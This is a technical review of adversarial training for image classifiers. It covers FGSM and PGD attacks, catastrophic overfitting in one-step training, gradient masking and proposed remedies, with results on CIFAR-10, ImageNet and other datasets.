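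In the one-pixel example, the random step moves x to either 0.625 or 0.375. From 0.625, the gradient step still goes the wrong way, to 0.75. At 0.375, x is already on the steep part of the score, so the gradient step moves it to 0.25 and flips the label. The randomised attack therefore finds the worst case half the time, while FGSM never does.

Against the trained Inception v3, an attack with a random start and one gradient step caused more errors than an attack with two gradient steps, which had an error rate of 58.3%. A first step along the gradient at the original image therefore helped the attack less than a step in a random direction.

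Their proposed remedy, ensemble adversarial training, generates some of the adversarial training examples using other networks whose weights stay fixed, so the network being trained cannot weaken them by distorting its own gradient. For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, this reduced the highest error under any transferred attack they tested from 34.5% to 27.0%, while the error on unaltered images rose from 19.8% to 20.2%. But it gave no robustness to multi-step attacks that used the network's own gradient.

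### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, kept the idea of adversarial training but used a stronger attack. They stated the goal as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of max J(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner maximisation finds the most harmful change to each image, and the outer minimisation finds weights that keep the loss low even after that change. Instead of taking FGSM's single step, Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with PGD, which corrects its direction as it goes:

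1. Start from a random point within ε of the image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point, and move every pixel a small distance in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip the total change to each pixel to between −ε and ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Update the weights using the final image and the correct label.

The weight update treats the altered image as fixed, as in FGSM training. Danskin's theorem shows that the resulting gradient gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, if the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth enough. Neither condition strictly holds here, since PGD finds only an approximate maximum and ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training.

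Their CIFAR-10 results show how misleading a test with FGSM alone can be. These are the accuracies of their wider network, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels:

| Training | Unaltered images | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD fooled the network trained on FGSM examples on every image, even though that network was by far the most accurate under FGSM. It was also more accurate under FGSM than on unaltered images, which Mądry and colleagues attributed to label leaking. A narrower network showed the same pattern. After FGSM training, its accuracy was 90.9% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD, whereas after PGD training it reached 43.7% under PGD. Mądry and colleagues noted that FGSM can still be a reasonable attack to train on when ε is small, because the loss is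 then often close enough to linear.

PGD training also needs a large enough network. On MNIST, the smallest networks trained this way gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

A larger PGD-trained MNIST network still classified 89.3% of the digits correctly at ε = 0.3 under the strongest attack tried, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. But MNIST is unusually easy. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that only about 6% of the pixels in an average digit lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so rounding every pixel to black or white removes most changes of up to 0.3. With this rounding, a network that had never trained on adversarial examples had an error of at most 11.4% under a multi-step attack. When they rotated the digits by 20 degrees before attacking them, the accuracy of both this network and the PGD-trained one fell to 65%.

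The PGD-trained MNIST network had learned something similar to rounding in its first layer. Mądry and colleagues suspected that this masked its gradient against attacks with a Euclidean limit. PGD could not make the network misclassify images even with Euclidean changes so large that they would probably alter what the image showed, but an attack that used no gradients showed that it was much more fragile. Training on a multi-step attack therefore does not rule out gradient masking for kinds of change other than those used in training.

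### Checking for false robustness

Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper whose result suggests that FGSM is a weak test. The paper reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.7, but an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier could really be that robust.

Even a multi-step attack can be too weak to expose masking. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied the sudden collapse that can occur partway through FGSM training by saving a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches. Between two saved versions, the cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00, and accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. After the collapse, accuracy under 3-step PGD rose to as much as 86%, although 10-step PGD still defeated the network.

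Researchers now often use AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning. One of them, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot interfere with it. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's creators tested more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy than previously reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. *Auto-ART* also describes later work in which TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, masked gradients under some settings.

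### The cost of taking more steps

Training on K-step PGD examples takes K input gradients and one weight gradient per batch. Seven-step training therefore takes eight gradient computations, compared with two for one-step training and one for ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps on MNIST, which takes 41.

Measured times are close to these counts. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists 5,418 minutes for seven-step training on CIFAR-10 and 780 for ordinary training, a ratio of about seven. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020) used attacks limited by Euclidean distance and needed 9.1 hours for seven steps, 2.9 for one step and 1.2 for ordinary training. The computation required was a serious obstacle on ImageNet, where two earlier projects cited by Shafahi and colleagues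 had used 53 and 128 graphics processors.

This extra computation gave researchers a reason to keep working on one-step training, and later tests showed that it can produce some resistance. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that a CIFAR-10 network trained with plain FGSM had 0.00% accuracy under PGD at the end of training, but 38.9% if they stopped training early.

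Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same kind of network with more than twenty methods. For each method, they kept the version from training that did best against 10-step PGD on held-out images, rather than automatically using the final one. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training took 1,996 seconds and reached 37.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD training took 6,954 seconds and reached 44.3%, or 50.5% with weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights from training. Pan and Yao describe weight averaging as part of every method's set-up, so 50.5% is probably the fairer figure to compare with FGSM's 37.3%.

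## Why does one-step training suddenly collapse, and can that be prevented?

Training on FGSM examples often gives a network real resistance to multi-step attacks for a while and then destroys it, usually within one epoch. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. The collapse ends in gradient masking and is hard to predict from the training loss. On CIFAR-10, the best remedies now bring one-step training to within half a percentage point of PGD training in less than half the time, but some of them fail on other datasets.

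### A random starting point

By 2020, most researchers considered FGSM too weak to train on. Wong and colleagues got good results from it by changing where the attack starts:

1. Change each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at this random point, and move each pixel by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Clip the total change to each pixel to between −ε and ε.
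4. Update the weights using only the altered image.

The randomised attack of Tramèr and colleagues, which takes two steps of ε/2, was less reliable for training. When Wong and colleagues used it to train MNIST networks with ten random seeds, accuracy under PGD averaged 35%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. With their own version, accuracy averaged 86%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

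They also shortened training with two standard techniques. The learning rate rose from zero to a peak and fell back again, and much of the arithmetic used half-precision numbers. These are their CIFAR-10 results for ε = 8/255, tested with 50-step PGD from ten random starts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| Random start, step of ε | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
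| Random start, step of 1.25ε | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step of 2ε | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues said their method was as effective as PGD training, comparing it with a published PGD result of 45.8% from a different network and a weaker test. In their own experiments, PGD training with the same speed-ups scored 4.6 points higher than their method but took more than five times as long.

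The best evidence that one-step training can produce real robustness comes from small MNIST networks, which could be checked with formal verification. This method proves whether any change within the limit flips the label, so its result does not depend on the strength of an attack. At ε = 0.1, it confirmed that 96.8% of the digits were robust after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

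On ImageNet, with changes of at most 2 brightness levels, one-step training reached 43.4% accuracy against PGD attacks in 12 hours. The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues, which uses each backward pass to update both the image and the weights, took 52 hours to reach 43.3%.

The two 0.0% results in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting. Wong and colleagues found that the learning-rate schedule and the length of training could also make it more likely. To catch it, they ran a five-step PGD attack on one training batch at the end of every epoch, and stopped training if accuracy suddenly fell. Stopping early gave plain FGSM its 38.9% accuracy under PGD, but clean accuracy was 71.1%, 14 points lower than after a full run.

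### One collapse, batch by batch

Pan trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and changes of up to 8 brightness levels. In a single epoch, accuracy on held-out images attacked with 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%. The network stayed accurate under FGSM, so nothing in the training run looked wrong. In reruns with three random seeds, the collapse happened between epochs 19 and 21 of a 100-epoch schedule.

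Saving the weights every 25 batches showed that the collapse took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. Over the 100 batches around it, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% even as the network lost its robustness.

Some images became vulnerable earlier than others. Pan followed 1,000 validation images and found that 16% of those the network had classified correctly under attack failed at least 100 batches before the median image. In most of these early failures, the correct label's score had been only slightly higher than the next best. Images failed in a similar order in a second, separately trained network (rank correlation 0.48).

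The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions gave a short warning, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Computing a PGD direction takes many gradients, but Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found a warning signal that takes almost no extra computation. They compare the input gradient at the start of the attack with the one at the altered image. One-step training already computes the first, and the backward pass for the weight update gives the second if it continues to the pixels. In their CIFAR-10 run, the similarity between the two gradients began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

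### Why the training loss hardly registers it

After a collapse, the FGSM step barely harms the network's predictions, so training on altered images becomes much like training on clean ones.

Pan measured how little the loss changes by comparing the current weights, w, with a running average of the weights from earlier batches, w̄. After the collapse, the average was still robust but the current weights were not. Pan then evaluated networks along the straight line between them:

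w(t) = w̄ + t(w − w̄), with t going from 0 to 1

Along these lines in weight space, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. The training loss therefore does little to move gradient descent back to the robust weights.

The loss may be less flat than this suggests. Pan's training used label smoothing that spreads 40% of the target probability over the labels. With ten labels, random guessing then gives a loss of 2.30, and the lowest possible loss is about 1.5. If Pan's measurement included the smoothing, a 7.5% change in the loss is roughly a sixth of the range between these two values.

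In another CIFAR-10 run, reported in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% as accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero. Such a large gain against the training attack should lower the training loss considerably. Minimising the loss may therefore sometimes favour the collapse as well as fail to prevent it, as it did in the one-pixel network that made FGSM step in the wrong direction.

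### Loss of local linearity

FGSM finds the worst change exactly if the input gradient is the same everywhere within ε of the image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network comes to this by comparing the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point η away. They called the average similarity gradient alignment:

average of cos(∇x J(θ, x, y), ∇x J(θ, x + η, y)), with each component of η random between −ε and ε

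Alignment is 1 if the loss is linear, and near 0 if the gradients at nearby points are unrelated. In their run, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch when training collapsed. Before that, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM had been almost as strong an attack as PGD.

The one-pixel network, s(x) = 1.2 − 0.4x − 8 · max(0, 0.4 − x), shows what alignment detects. With one pixel, the cosine between two gradients is 1 if they have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. For x = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, random points lie between 0.25 and 0.75, and 30% of them are below 0.4, where the gradient's sign is opposite to its sign at x. The alignment is therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Reversing the slope above 0.4 makes FGSM find the worst case. The gradient then has the same sign everywhere, so the alignment is 1.

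Andriushchenko and Flammarion also used linearity to explain why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues had suggested that it helps by making some of the pixel changes smaller. Plain FGSM changes nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so a network might learn to resist only changes of that size. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network on PGD examples but forced every pixel's final change to be either −ε or ε. The network's accuracy under PGD was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so varying the size of the changes was unnecessary, at least with a multi-step attack.

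Their alternative explanation is that a random start, followed by clipping, makes the average change smaller, and the linear approximation is more accurate for small changes. With ε = 8/255 and a step of 1.25ε, the typical change is about 7 levels, so they tried FGSM with a step of 7 levels and no randomness. With early stopping in all three runs, this reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for a random start and 36.4% for a step of 8 levels without one. The explanation also accounts for the failure of a 2ε step, after which clipping leaves the change to every pixel at −ε or ε, as in plain FGSM.

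The random start only moves the collapse to a larger ε. It raised the largest ε at which training worked from 6 levels to 9, but at 10 levels accuracy under PGD was zero.

The collapse also happened in a network with a single layer of four filters, so it does not require a deep network. One of the filters had turned into an edge detector that amplified small noise, and setting it to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

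### Drift of the weights

Pan argues that the random noise in gradient descent can move the weights from robust to collapsed values, because the training loss differs so little between the two that nothing pulls the weights back. Averaging the weights over many batches would cancel much of this noise, so the averaged weights would stay robust.

The averaged weights behaved roughly as predicted. During Pan's collapse, they kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD. In 11 other CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and did not collapse in the other seven.

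However, this argument holds only if the drift has no preferred direction. Pan states that plain FGSM training violates this condition, because its drift eventually moves the average too. If the weights keep moving the same way, noise alone cannot explain it, so something in the training, such as a loss that rewards the collapse, must be pushing them.

### A learned trigger

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a network by adding a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that FGSM changes can accidentally become weak triggers. It suggests that the network learns to predict the correct label from the change itself, through a separate pathway from the one it uses for the rest of the image. This resembles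 the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found, but the paper uses the idea to explain the sudden loss of robustness.

They tested this mostly with changes of up to 16 levels. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a random start ended with 80.8% clean accuracy, 76.6% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Zhao and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that penalised FGSM changes that resembled the average change for their class. With this term, the same network ended with 34.0% accuracy under 10-step PGD. The term also prevented the collapse in a second network, on CIFAR-100, and with another one-step method.

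This suggests, though not conclusively, that patterns shared within a class play a part. After a collapse, the changes for different classes overlapped almost completely in their measurements, so any class pattern must be a small part of the change. The printed formula also depends on the weights only through the sign function, whose derivative is zero, so their program presumably used a smooth substitute, which might have stabilised training for some other reason.

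A trigger could show up as label leaking, where accuracy is higher under FGSM than on clean images. Zhao and colleagues found this in only some of their networks. On CIFAR-100, their collapsed ResNet-18 had 47.4% accuracy under FGSM and 39.4% on clean images, which is consistent with a trigger. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was lower under FGSM than on clean images.

### Where the explanations conflict

The three explanations could describe the same event, in which the weights move, the loss near the images becomes curved, and the FGSM change stops being harmful. In some networks, the change also starts to reveal the label.

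Zhao and colleagues and Pan disagree about which weights are responsible. Zhao and colleagues found that collapsed networks contain individual weights far from the average for their layer. Penalising these outliers prevented the collapse in all three of their runs, while ordinary L2 weight decay did not. Pan found that the change was spread more widely. Restoring the 20% of weight matrices that had changed most to their earlier values raised accuracy under PGD only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. These findings may both be correct, because the experiments used different values of ε and the matrices that changed most overall need not contain the most extreme individual weights.

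Penalties on poor gradient alignment, on class patterns and on outlying weights each prevented the collapse in the experiments that introduced them. These results do not establish what causes the collapse, because a penalty can stop it by blocking any necessary step, even one that is only a consequence of something earlier.

### How the main remedies work

Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty to the loss on FGSM examples. The penalty is a chosen constant times (1 minus the gradient alignment). Without the constant, it is 0.6 for the one-pixel network on which FGSM fails and zero for the version with the reversed slope, so the penalty favours the network that FGSM can attack correctly.

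Minimising the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, as in double backpropagation, which made training about three times slower. In their experiments, the penalty prevented the collapse for changes of up to 32 levels, and in training runs of up to 200 epochs. But when Zhao and colleagues tried it with changes of 16 levels, all three runs collapsed, ending at 0.0% accuracy under PGD. The training settings differed, and the method may need a carefully chosen penalty strength.

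N-FGSM, a method from 2022, keeps the random start but draws it from a wider range and leaves out the clipping. Suppose the limit ε is 8 levels, the random start shifts a pixel by +6, and the gradient step adds 10. With clipping, the pixel ends at +8, so only 2 of the 10 levels from the gradient remain. N-FGSM leaves it at +16. The altered image can then exceed ε, but ε only has to limit the attacker, not the training examples.

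N-FGSM is hard to reconcile with the idea that a random start helps by making the changes to each image smaller. If the gradient step has size ε, adding unclipped noise makes the typical change larger than in plain FGSM. A random start may also help because the gradient is taken at many different points around each image. For the attack to fail, the network would have to distort its gradient at most of them.

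*A penalty on nonlinearity.* Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, penalise the gap between the true loss and its linear estimate:

|J(x + δ) − J(x) − δ · ∇x J(x)|

In the three-pixel example, the gap for the FGSM change is 0.784 − 0.694 = 0.09. But a penalty at the FGSM point alone can be small even when there is a harmful point elsewhere. In the misleading one-pixel network, the gap is only 0.001 at the FGSM point but 0.46 at the harmful point on the other side. Li and Yu therefore start from a random point and include the penalty in the attack, so that the single step is chosen to increase both nonlinearity and loss.

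On CIFAR-10, their method reached 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 41.5% for a random start alone and 44.1% for gradient alignment. An epoch took 1.5 minutes, compared with 3.3 for gradient alignment. Also keeping the training loss from falling below a chosen level raised that accuracy to 45.8%.

*Resetting to averaged weights.* Pan checks accuracy under 10-step PGD on validation images after every epoch. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best so far, the program replaces the current weights with their running average. In healthy runs, accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points, while every collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6. With a threshold of 10 points, one run reset an epoch too late and ended with 7.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.6% for a threshold of 8.

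Resetting did not work for plain FGSM training, which ended with 38.3% because its average was deteriorating too. Pan combined resetting with a stronger one-step method that penalises differences between the network's scores for the clean and altered images. Two of four runs of this method collapsed without resets, but none of four collapsed with them, and accuracy under AutoAttack then averaged 50.45%. Pan notes that, with only four runs, this result is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

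### The FastAT Benchmark

Published results for these methods come from different networks and training schedules, so they are hard to compare. Pan and Yao avoided this in their FastAT Benchmark by rewriting all the methods in one program. On CIFAR-10, they used each method to train a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, batch size and label smoothing, and no additional data. They ran each method with three random seeds.

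The main test was AutoAttack, which counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all four of its attacks. You and Lee (2025) list the attacks in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the usual loss, and the other raises a loss based on differences between the network's scores, which still gives a useful gradient when the network is very confident. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack.

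These are some of the CIFAR-10 results for changes of up to 8 levels:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 1,941 |
| FGSM with gradient alignment | 79.4% | 48.0% | 5,612 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 2,937 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 |

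LIET aims to remove label information from one-step training. NuAT penalises differences between the scores for clean and altered images, measured over a whole batch. Both came within half a point of PGD training under AutoAttack and took about 40% as long. Gradient alignment lost most of one-step training's speed advantage. N-FGSM was more than ten points better than plain FGSM and took no longer.

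With other training settings, You and Lee reached a similar result. Their best one-step method in a comparable test, FGSM-PGI, starts each attack from a change saved from earlier epochs. It had 48.4% accuracy under AutoAttack after 0.89 hours of training, while ten-step PGD had 48.3% after 2.34 hours.

### What the best checkpoint hides

Pan and Yao tested the best version of each network, which is a sensible way to choose a network to use but hides collapses. Plain FGSM's training run destroyed the network's robustness and left most of its 100 epochs useless, yet its score of 37.3% looks only moderately weak. The chosen version's low clean accuracy, 69.2%, suggests that it comes from early in training.

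In Zhao and colleagues' tests with changes of up to 16 levels, the best version of their random-start network had 54.7% clean accuracy and 26.0% accuracy under 10-step PGD, while the final version had 80.8% and 0.0%.

Large differences between runs can also suggest that some of them collapsed. In the FastAT Benchmark, ELLE, a method that encourages a linear loss, averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give those numbers.

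Choosing a network by its validation accuracy under PGD can also select a collapsed one. In one of Pan's runs, validation accuracy under 10-step PGD stayed at 59%, while test accuracy under AutoAttack was about 8%. Pan suggests that the network had memorised the validation distribution, and found no validation measure that would have detected the collapse.

### Other datasets

The best method on CIFAR-10 doesn't always do well on other datasets. Under AutoAttack, NuAT reached 14.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 10.2% on Tiny ImageNet, while PGD training with weight averaging reached 26.9% and 19.8%. LIET did much better than NuAT, with 26.6% and 19.9%, and took 40% as long as PGD training on Tiny ImageNet. Pan's method also worked on all three datasets, but only after the strength of its penalties was changed for each.

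Teymourian and colleagues found a more serious failure on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, where N-FGSM reached 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. They tried other settings of the existing methods, but none worked well on PathMNIST without doing much worse on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

Their own method, SORA, adjusts the size of the attack step during training. If the gradient at the altered image is similar to the gradient at the start, the loss is nearly linear and the step can be long. If the two gradients differ, the next step is shorter, since a long one might jump over the harmful region. Each pixel then moves by a random fraction of the chosen step. SORA sets the step size using gradients from earlier batches, so it needs no extra passes through the network.

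Using the same settings on every dataset, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST. On ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, it reached 18.6%, compared with 15.5% for N-FGSM and 0.0% for plain FGSM.

Teymourian and colleagues attribute the collapse to training with changes of a fixed size. After a collapse at 8 levels, their network had low accuracy under FGSM at 2 levels but high accuracy at 6. But their tests on PathMNIST suggest that adapting the step matters more than varying it at random. Removing the random fractions lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the adaptive step lowered it to 17.2%.

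### What became of the ordinary loss

Goodfellow and colleagues gave half the weight in their objective to the loss on unaltered images. Wong and colleagues left that loss out, which is equivalent to setting α = 0 in the 2014 formula. Most one-step methods based on their work, including N-FGSM and gradient alignment, do the same. Li and Yu's penalty includes the loss on the unaltered image, but only to measure nonlinearity.

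Two of the strongest recent methods, NuAT and Pan's method, have brought back the ordinary loss. They apply it only to unaltered images, and use the altered images to penalise changes in the scores. The rearranged 2014 objective has the same structure, an ordinary loss plus a penalty on the effect of the attack, but uses a different penalty.

You and Lee derived a similar objective from the usual loss. As a function of the network's scores, this loss is convex and its curvature is at most ½, which gives an upper limit on the loss after an attack. If f is the list of scores for the clean image and Δ is the change in the scores, the limit is

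J(f) + Δ · ∇f J(f) + ¼‖Δ‖²

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the other two depend on how much the attack moves the scores. Training on this limit instead of the adversarial loss raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.2% to 47.0% for N-FGSM and from 48.3% to 49.9% for PGD training. It lowered the accuracy of Wong and colleagues' random-start method from 43.3% to 38.5% under AutoAttack and from 84.3% to 71.1% on clean images. You and Lee think this method often produces poor adversarial examples, which makes the penalty smooth the loss in the wrong places.
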